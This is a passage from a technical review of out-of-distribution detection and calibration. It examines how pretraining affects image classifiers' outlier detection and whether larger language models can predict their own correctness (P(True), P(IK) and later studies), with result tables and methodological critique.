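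Hendrycks and colleagues used a 40-2 Wide ResNet, which has 40 layers of twice the usual width. They trained one copy from scratch on the target dataset for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They pretrained the other copy for 100 epochs on the thousand classes of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels to match CIFAR, and then fine-tuned all its weights for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The third target was Tiny ImageNet, which consists of 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. For this target, they left those 200 classes out of the pretraining data and fine-tuned for 20 epochs.

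The OOD score was maximum softmax probability. Each target dataset had eight sets of outliers: three kinds of synthetic image (two of them pure noise), textures, house numbers, two collections of scenes, and one of object photographs similar to the target data. The AUROCs below are averages over the eight sets and five runs.

| Target dataset | OOD AUROC, from scratch | OOD AUROC, pretrained | RMS calibration error, from scratch | RMS calibration error, pretrained |
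|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | 8.5% | 4.2% |

About 86% of the large gain in OOD detection that pretraining brings on CIFAR-100 comes from the two outlier sets made of noise. The network trained from scratch scored close to chance on these sets (48.8% and 52.3%), while the pretrained network scored 96.5% and 98.8%. Over the other six sets, the average rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%, and with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, the near-OOD case, the score fell slightly from 75.5% to 75.3%.

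On Tiny ImageNet, pretraining made detection worse on four of the eight sets, and the average gain disappears when the Gaussian noise set is excluded. CIFAR-10 is the only target for which detection improved on all eight sets, including the near-OOD set of CIFAR-100 images (from 87.1% to 90.7%). These results from small networks therefore give little support to the idea that pretraining generally helps with realistic outliers, although they show that it can fix a severe failure on noise.

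Pretraining at least halved the RMS calibration error on every dataset, and on CIFAR-100 it reduced the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.3% to 2.5%. The choice of pretraining data made little difference. A network pretrained on Places365, a collection of scenes, had an RMS error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.9% after ImageNet. Temperature scaling after pretraining lowered the error on Tiny ImageNet further, from 4.15% to 3.55%.

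Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for temperature scaling on the networks trained from scratch. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling removed most of a large network's miscalibration. Pretraining may have corrected much of the uniform overconfidence that temperature scaling would also correct. This would still be useful, because temperature scaling needs labelled data held out from training, but the benefit would be smaller than the table suggests.

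The training schedules also differed. The networks trained from scratch were trained on each CIFAR image 100 times, and the pretrained ones only 10 times, with a small learning rate. If overconfidence builds up after a network has fitted its training images, as Guo and colleagues argued, a short schedule should reduce it. Pretraining makes a short schedule possible, so anyone who trains this way still gets the benefit. But the experiment can't separate the effect of better starting features from the effect of stopping sooner.

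Higher accuracy is another possible explanation, since a network that becomes more accurate without becoming more confident is less overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report accuracy for the networks in the table. Their evidence that pretraining does not change accuracy comes from networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, those networks scored 87.3% without pretraining and 87.1% with it. In another experiment, some CIFAR-10 classes had far fewer training images than others, and pretraining cut the error rate from 15.8% to 7.2% even when the imbalance was mildest. The pretrained networks in the calibration test may therefore also have been more accurate.

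### Vision transformers on near-OOD images

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, later reported a large gain on the near-OOD tests, where the small networks had gained so little. It used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. After the transformers were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 96%, compared with a previous best of 85%.

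That result leaves little room for improvement. Fort and colleagues also reached about 96% when they tried to pick out CIFAR-10 images by eye from a mixture of the two datasets. Several of the transformer's worst errors came from problems in the data. One image labeled "cat" in CIFAR-10 shows a fox, and vans appear among both CIFAR-10's automobiles and CIFAR-100's buses.

The comparison with the previous best changes several factors at once, since the earlier result came from a different type of model. Fort and colleagues ran further tests that help separate the effects of these factors. All the networks below were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. According to the paper, they were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

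| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | Yes | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | Yes | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer, stopped early | Yes | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer | No | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

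The pretrained ResNet-50 scored below the previous best of 85%, so pretraining on a large dataset was not enough by itself to beat it. Architecture also mattered, since the transformer's Mahalanobis score was about five points better than the wide ResNet-101's, although the ResNet was slightly more accurate. The MLP-Mixer did almost as well as the transformer without using attention, the operation that defines transformers, so attention does not seem essential.

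Jouet, Duhart and colleagues (2023), in *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection*, also found that pretrained transformers detect outliers better than pretrained convolutional networks. But their main transformer had about eight times as many parameters as the convolutional network, so size may explain part of the difference.

The last two rows of the table give the fairest comparison, because Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the labelled model early to match the unlabelled model's accuracy. Pretraining with labels raised the Mahalanobis score by about four points and the softmax score by more than seven. Longer fine-tuning raised the labelled model's Mahalanobis score by another 2.5 points and its accuracy by about two points.

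The results don't include the same transformer trained only on CIFAR-100, so the 11-point improvement over the earlier record can't be attributed to pretraining data alone.

Fort and colleagues also tested detection when some outliers are known in advance. They trained a simple classifier on the transformer's features to recognise both the 100 familiar classes and the 10 outlier classes, and used the total probability of the familiar classes as the score. AUROC rose to 98.7% with one labelled image per outlier class and to over 99% with ten. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per outlier class gave only 88.7%. Fine-tuning evidently rearranges the pretrained features so that outliers are easier to separate.

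Providing only the names of the outlier classes can be enough to detect them well. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Given only the CIFAR-100 class names, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%. When Fort and colleagues added the CIFAR-10 class names as alternatives, this rose to 94.7% (the paper's introduction gives 94.8%), without any training on either dataset. CLIP's features already distinguished the two sets of classes, but the score reflected this only after the outlier classes were named. Nobody can list the classes of unforeseen inputs in advance, so these results do not measure the same ability as the 96%.

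### Genetic sequences and text

Fort and colleagues found a similar improvement on DNA. The task was to recognise ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 from fragments 250 letters long, and to flag fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The previous best AUROC, from a convolutional network, was 66%. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters, 15% of the total, and then fine-tuned it on the ten classes. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 77%, and ten labelled examples per outlier class raised it to 86%.

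This comparison also lacked a transformer trained from scratch, and accuracy on the familiar classes rose from 85.9% to 89.8%. The pretraining data also included unlabelled fragments from 60 further classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the transformer had trained on bacteria outside its ten classes, though not on those in the test. The detector was still weak in practice, because a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar fragments also flagged 68% of the familiar ones, down from 78% for the convolutional network.

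Fort and colleagues cite *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and others, 2020) as evidence that pretraining also improves OOD detection for text. But a pretrained language model can still be a very poor detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from many genres.

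Li and colleagues set the softmax threshold to accept 95% of the familiar pairs. It also accepted 95.6% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, so detection there was no better than chance. This may be harmless, since SNLI uses the same three labels and a good model could label many of its pairs correctly. Accepting 82.6% of the pairs from QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, is a more serious failure. Pretraining may still have improved detection, but the test included no version of BART without pretraining for comparison.

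### Outlier classes in the pretraining data

Li and colleagues also give a reason to expect pretraining to help. A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then used dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. Pretraining on thousands of classes requires many more distinctions, some of which will later separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

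By the same reasoning, the benefit should be largest when the outlier classes are in the pretraining data. A good score may then be weak evidence that the model can detect classes it has never seen. This is a concern for the 96% result because Hendrycks and colleagues had identified 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 in the thousand-class version of ImageNet alone, and ImageNet-21k is far broader. Fort and colleagues report no experiment that removed such classes.

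Hendrycks and colleagues repeated some of their robustness experiments without the 153 classes in the pretraining data, and the results changed little. Accuracy on adversarial images, for example, fell by about one percentage point. CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset in those experiments, so the control shows that pretraining can help without examples of the classes that the network will later have to recognise. It does not show whether pretraining helps with outliers from classes that the network has never seen.

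One of the paper's OOD tests used outlier classes that neither stage of training had included. The in-distribution dataset was Tiny ImageNet, and the near-OOD images came from ImageNet classes outside the thousand used in pretraining. Pretraining lowered the AUROC slightly, from 72.7% to 71.7%. However, this result comes from one small network and low-resolution images, and the larger models discussed below did better.

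In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of overlap directly. They took models pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-100. Some of the outliers were held-out ImageNet photographs, which match the pretraining data in both content and style. Others were low-resolution images from CIFAR-10 and LSUN, a collection of scenes, which Miyai and colleagues counted as dissimilar to the pretraining data. The table gives softmax AUROCs for one size of vision transformer, pretrained either with labels or by one of two methods that don't use them (iBOT and DINO).

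| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 outliers | LSUN outliers | ImageNet outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 89.5% |
| iBOT, without labels | 78.5% | 74.4% | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| DINO, without labels | 76.5% | 73.3% | 78.2% | 56.6% |

Overlap between the outliers and the pretraining data can make detection much easier or much harder. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Pretraining with labels pulls images of the same class together, so the outliers form compact groups away from the familiar classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the outliers scattered, and some fall within the region that the final layer assigns to a familiar class. The weakness is partly due to the softmax score, because comparing an input's features directly with those of its nearest neighbours in the reference data detects these outliers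 much better.

These numbers also weaken the objection to the 96% result. Pretraining with labels did not visibly improve detection of CIFAR-10 outliers, even though CIFAR-10's classes overlap with ImageNet's. It visibly helped only with outliers that also matched the pretraining images in style. However, Fort and colleagues used a much larger pretraining set and fine-tuned every weight, so class overlap may have helped their transformer more.

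Overlap between the pretraining data and the outliers is harder to avoid for models that classify ImageNet itself. Li and colleagues evaluated 54 models with ImageNet-OOD, a set of outliers drawn from ImageNet-21k. They saw a jump in AUROC, but almost no change in accuracy, for the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Li and colleagues treat this result as a special case because those models had trained on the outlier classes with labels.

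Some of the gain seems to extend to classes outside the pretraining data. *In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, a set of individually checked outlier images for ImageNet, and split its results by whether each outlier class occurs in ImageNet-21k. Most models did better on the classes that occur there, but models pretrained only on ImageNet-21k were the best detectors in both groups. One group has only nine classes, and the two differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is still the most relevant evidence here that large-scale pretraining helps with classes the model has not seen, in contrast to the slight loss on Tiny ImageNet in 2019.

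Pretraining on more images does not guarantee a better detector. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) compared vision transformers with different pretraining and found the strongest detectors among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k. In many cases, CLIP pretraining was at most slightly better than training on ImageNet alone, even though CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of images. This result and the 2021 experiments on transformers pretrained with and without labels both suggest that detailed class labels provide much of the benefit.

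Overlap between the pretraining data and the out-of-distribution test data is not always a flaw. Developers now pretrain on so much of the web that many inputs outside a classifier's task will resemble something in the pretraining data, and a detector that handles those inputs well is useful. But a good score on such a test would mislead a hospital that wants to catch scans from a new type of machine, if no similar scans existed when the model was pretrained.

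### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Pretraining usually raises accuracy, so better detection might be a side effect of better classification. One way to check is to raise accuracy by other means. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of a ResNet-50 that differed in training methods, such as how images were altered during training. All were trained only on ImageNet to keep outliers out of the training data. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC with 21 detectors on eight sets of outliers.

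Among models with the same training data and architecture, out-of-distribution detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, extra accuracy did not bring better detection, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Many of the less accurate models had been trained to resist adversarial images, which lowers accuracy. Among the more accurate models, some training methods, such as blending pairs of images, compressed the features and made familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

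Among vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, however, *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* found that more accurate models tended to be better at detection on NINCO, with a rank correlation of 0.88. That figure is for a single detector, which uses the largest logit, whereas Krumpl and colleagues averaged over 21 detectors. In their study, the decline also varied in strength between detectors, and one showed no decline. The relation between accuracy and detection is therefore too unstable to explain what pretraining does.

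Models pretrained on the same data can reach nearly the same accuracy but differ in how well they detect outliers. *In or Out?* includes two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with accuracies of 86.0% and 85.7% on ImageNet. They were tested on the NINCO classes that do not occur in ImageNet-21k. With a softmax threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the first model accepted 56.5% of the outliers and the second accepted 75.1%. The models differed in training method and image resolution, which evidently also affect detection.

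Even heavily pretrained classifiers miss most of the hardest outliers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes in ImageNet's validation set and found 655 photographs of things that belong to none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed or species. These photographs were collected in the same way as the photographs of the thousand classes, so a detector can use few differences in style to tell them apart.

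Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. A ResNet-50, the only classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes alone, did worst, accepting 80.2% of the outliers even with its best detector. The best result was 64.4%, from a model with seven billion parameters and far more pretraining data. The classifiers also differed in architecture and size, so the gap of about 16 points does not measure the effect of pretraining alone.

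## Whether larger language models know what they know

Few of the experiments on pretrained image classifiers varied only the network's size. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) came closer to this with language models. It compared four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. Scale here therefore means the number of parameters and the computing power that grows with it, not the amount of data.

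In this work, a model "knows what it knows" in the narrow sense that some probability it produces predicts whether its answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues obtained such probabilities in several ways, starting with prompts that show the model all the possible answers and ending with questions that show it none.

### Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions

A typical multiple-choice prompt contains the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and finally the word "Answer". The model's probabilities for the three letters serve as its confidence, so the measure does not depend on how an answer is worded.

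Kadavath and colleagues tested models on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. ECE fell as the models grew, and it fell further when the prompt contained five worked examples. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, including on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, where Nakkiran and colleagues later expected base models to be poorly calibrated. The two positions are compatible because Nakkiran and colleagues meant answers that the model writes itself, while here the right answer is among the options in the prompt.

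The size trend is harder to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' measurements, in which even small base models were mostly well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence from sampled answers, whereas the lettered format also requires a model to match each option's content to its letter, which small models may be bad at. Format does affect calibration, which was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice in full. Accuracy also rose with size, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. The surveys of many models also examine this relationship.

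A model can choose from a list just by comparing the options. To test whether models could also reject all of them, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration on the replaced option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not fix this. The replacement makes some questions ambiguous, but Kadavath and colleagues judged that it works for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

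In a true-or-false prompt, the model sees a question and one proposed answer, with no alternatives to compare, and judges whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. Kadavath and colleagues built a test of this kind from BIG-Bench, using the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each question. Calibration again improved with model size, and the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

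### P(True): judging the model's own answers

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "(A) True" when the same prompt shows it a question and the answer it has just given. The model answers the open question at a sampling temperature of 1, so its answers follow its own probabilities. The tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in the missing last word of a passage), GSM8K and HumanEval (short Python programs).

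Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging a random wrong option, because its mistakes tend to be ones it rates as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Larger models judged more accurately, but their answers were also harder for every model to judge. The gain in accuracy outweighed the added difficulty, so self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases.

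The main failure was that P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples from the task. Kadavath and colleagues used a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples, which they counted as zero-shot because the examples did not come from the test. With this prompt, P(True) typically stayed close to 50%. On arithmetic, the largest model gave nearly every answer a score above 50%, whether it was right or wrong, although right answers still tended to score higher. Putting twenty judged examples from the same task into the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. Like temperature scaling, this method requires labelled examples, so scale alone did not make P(True) well calibrated.

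Showing the model more of its own answers also improved its self-evaluation, considerably on short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and HumanEval. In one sample prompt, a question about who the third president was is followed by five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington) and then by the question of whether James Monroe is right. Short-answer tasks probably gained more because repeated answers show which one the model gives most often, while long solutions rarely repeat word for word.

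Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than the model's answers overall, and that this gap grew with model size. They took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them, but the gap can grow without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of all answers are right, 17% of the accepted ones are right, a gain of 12 points. If half of all answers are right, 80% of the accepted ones are right, a gain of 30 points. The AUROC results are better evidence because AUROC does not depend directly on how many answers are right.

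The Brier score misleads in the other direction. On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, it did not improve steadily with size, because the small models nearly always failed and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. A model that is right 2% of the time and gives every answer a 2% chance of being right has a Brier score of about 0.02, while one that is right half the time and gives every answer a 50% chance has a worse score of 0.25. Yet neither model's estimates distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

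Kadavath and colleagues also estimated the entropy of each model's answers from 200 samples, expecting varied answers to indicate guessing. As the models grew, this measure got worse at identifying the HumanEval problems they could solve, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted probability that a model will answer a question correctly, given only the question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model for each TriviaQA question and counted the correct ones. They added a value head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question into one probability. They fine-tuned the whole model with log loss, so the best prediction for a question with 20 correct answers out of 30 is 67%.

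The larger models were well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions, as the theory of proper losses would suggest, though the smallest had higher calibration error. P(IK) is a dedicated uncertainty method trained on labelled answers, so the size trend here concerns how much usable information a large model provides to such a method.

A model can have a high P(IK) without having knowledge in the everyday sense. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, for instance, a model would be right about 75% of the time by picking at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans.

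One sample question asks which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The largest model gave it a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised P(IK) to 78%, although training had included only questions without added context. Hints had a similar effect on GSM8K problems. P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution, rose less for hints that led to a wrong answer, and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. P(IK) therefore depends on the information in the prompt, but wrong hints can inflate it.

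Transfer to other tasks was much less reliable. The table compares the 52-billion-parameter model after P(IK) training on TriviaQA alone with the same model after P(IK) training on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and a set of Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
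| TriviaQA | 86.4% | 87.3% | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 60.6% | 85.3% | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 62.4% | 75.2% | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems even better than trivia questions. Arithmetic may be an easy test, since the problems ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, and their difficulty is easy to see from the problems themselves. Calibration transferred less well. The Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194 after training on trivia alone and fell to 0.042 once training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was so low for every passage that the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would give.

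Among models trained on TriviaQA alone, larger ones also generally had higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the largest model on GSM8K, because the task was too hard for the others, so their results don't show a size trend for it. Adding three tasks to the training raised the GSM8K AUROC by almost 13 points, but P(IK) on GSM8K changed from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

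### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

P(IK) could be accurate without reflecting what a particular model knows. Some questions are obscure to everyone, and a classifier that recognised them would predict most models' failures. To test whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or only this general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture and similar ability but different pretraining data. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

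Model A alone answered 650 of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and model B alone answered 826. On the questions that only A got right, the average P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was 46.3% for A and 40.9% for B. On those that only B got right, it was 40.8% for A and 47.7% for B. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it could answer than on those that only the other could, but only by about six percentage points.

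A second experiment trained each model to predict both its own success and the other's.

| Model trained as the predictor | AUROC for A's success | AUROC for B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| B | 86.3% | 87.2% |

If self-knowledge were important, each model should have predicted itself clearly better than the other model did, but this was true only of B. B may simply have been the better predictor, which would raise both figures in its row. Averaging over the two targets removes that effect and leaves an advantage of about 1.3 points for self-prediction. Since the other model reached about 85%, most of what P(IK) captured was also available to it.

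Later work found similar results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When shown only the question, neither model predicted its own success better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence because Llama answered about 78% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

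When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. That could also explain Kadavath and colleagues' finding that large models judge everyone's answers better. P(True) may then improve with size mainly because larger models know more about the world, rather than because they have any special access to their own workings.

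Another difficulty is that models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal state after reading the question or another model's. Across all questions, a model's own state was generally no better a predictor than the best of the other models' states.

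On questions where two models disagreed, classifiers predicted a model's success on factual questions about 5% better from its own state than from the other model's, but there was no advantage for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage for facts comes from each model retrieving particular memories. The 5% figure overstates the practical benefit, because a classifier that relies on the other model's chance of success will inevitably do badly when the two disagree. The comparison still supports Kadavath and colleagues' original interpretation that models have some self-knowledge about facts, but not much.

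A general sense of which questions are hard would produce much the same improvement in prediction with model size, so the improvement alone doesn't show that larger models are better at knowing what they know. The source of a good prediction may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check.

### Size comparisons in 2026

Kadavath and colleagues varied model size 65-fold while keeping the amount of training data and the tests the same. But four sizes from one laboratory cannot establish a law, and with only one model at each size, we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Accuracy also rose with size, which complicates the comparison, and the open-ended tests covered only a handful of tasks. The series also doesn't show what happens when training data grow along with model size.

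A newer series from a different model family supports the trend for discrimination. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models factual questions and asked whether they could answer each one correctly. The score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no", which is similar to P(IK) but requires no training. They then trained the models directly on this judgement. The last column is calculated from their reported gains.

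| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy before training | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 35% | 52.9% | 78.4% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| 7 billion | 53% | 72.4% | 81.2% |
| 14 billion | 66% | 76.2% | 79.2% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 81.9% | 82.9% |

Before training, the two smallest models were close to chance and the largest reached 82%. Scores rose with size except for a small drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters. Training removed most of the difference, leaving the 1.5-billion-parameter model within five points of the 32-billion one. The smallest model's gain is less convincing because its accuracy fell by 14 points during training. A modest amount of dedicated training therefore provided much of the same benefit as scale, at least on questions like those used in training.

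Fu and colleagues also found that self-knowledge does not always improve with knowledge. Fine-tuning on facts raised accuracy in all seven models they tested but lowered the AUROC of the judgement in six. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12 points of accuracy and lost 22 points of AUROC. The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B, was more accurate before fine-tuning (74%) than any of the Qwen models but had an AUROC of only 67.2%, so the trend within one family is a poor guide to comparisons between families.

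The trend disappears in a comparison of models from different families. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested P(True) on four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose size is not public. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, which is drawn from medical entrance exams. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the AUROC of P(True).

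| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% / 71% | 56% / 62% | 42% / 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% / 51% | 60% / 51% | 40% / 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% / 73% | 48% / 66% | 31% / 67% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48% / 71% | 38% / 67% | 19% / 67% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36% / 57% | 35% / 67% | 20% / 65% |

GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate as the 3-billion-parameter Ministral on medical questions, but no better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct. The paper concludes that "calibration" stays stable across model sizes. However, its score is an AUROC, which measures this ranking ability, called discrimination, and not whether the stated probabilities were correct.

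This result does not refute the trend that Kadavath and colleagues found. The five models differ in developer, training data and post-training as well as size. Each model also judged its own answers, and the 2022 experiments showed that a weaker model's answers are easier to judge, so equal AUROCs do not imply equal skill as a judge. GPT-OSS-120B's chance-level results may be partly due to the method, which reads the probability of a single token from a model trained to reason before answering. On MedMCQA, the plain likelihood of its answers had an AUROC of 74%, so that likelihood did contain information about correctness. The comparison is still relevant to someone choosing between released models, because the most accurate model may not be the best at identifying its own errors.

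Kapikiran and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 and Ministral the models' own candidate answers alongside a "none of the above" option, and treated a high probability for that option as a warning of error. AUROC improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. Kadavath and colleagues had found that their models gave the option too little probability, but even a probability that is always too low can still be higher when every candidate is wrong than when one is right.

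### Predicting a model's success rate

The target behind P(IK) has also had a revival. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call it capability calibration: a confidence should equal the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are right. They estimated that share from 100 answers per question. Let $\mu$ be the true share, $s$ the predicted one, and $C$ the correctness of a single answer, 1 or 0. Then

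$$(s-\mu)^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr]-\mu(1-\mu).$$

The last term is the variation between answers to the same question, and corresponds to the Brier score's refinement term. The new target therefore does not penalise a predictor for the randomness of sampling. This is useful for deciding in advance how many times to attempt a problem.

Yang and colleagues measured a model's confidence in three ways. They asked it whether it could answer a question, yes or no (their version of P(True), which shows the question but no answer), asked it to state a probability in words, and used a linear probe on its internal states. They also included a baseline of random confidences. A stricter baseline is a constant equal to the model's average accuracy, and its Brier score can be calculated from their figures. The table gives Brier scores on TriviaQA.

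| Model | Constant confidence | Yes-or-no question | Stated probability | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.191 | 0.170 | 0.272 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.116 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.158 | 0.244 | 0.120 | 0.103 |

Without training, only two of the six results beat the constant. The probe beat it for all three models. On harder factual questions from SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B answered about 3% correctly, but its yes-or-no score was 0.601, about what a constant confidence of 80% would give. Recalibration with labelled questions lowered the score to 0.028.

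The largest of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, had by far the best stated probabilities, which is consistent with a benefit from size. But the models come from three developers with different training methods, and the study doesn't compare different sizes within a model family, so it isn't evidence for or against the trend.

Yang and colleagues found that transfer is still difficult. Probes trained on TriviaQA and tested on GSM8K had Brier scores of 0.138 for Olmo and 0.241 for Qwen, against 0.036 and 0.038 for probes trained on GSM8K itself. The gpt-oss-20b probe's score of 0.027 is weak evidence of transfer, because the model solves 96% of these problems and a constant confidence of 96% would also score well. Training on both datasets gave Olmo nearly the best score on each, much as wider training had helped Kadavath and colleagues' largest model. On MMLU, however, the combined probe did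 worse than either single-dataset probe.

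## Detecting unfamiliar inputs as pretrained models grow

A language model can improve at predicting its own mistakes without improving at OOD detection, because an unfamiliar question may be easy and a familiar one hard. Two recent studies seem to disagree about how much scale helps OOD detection. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports that detection improves and the choice of detector matters less as pretrained models grow. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong thing, and that larger models do not fix this.

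### Two detectors that need no labels

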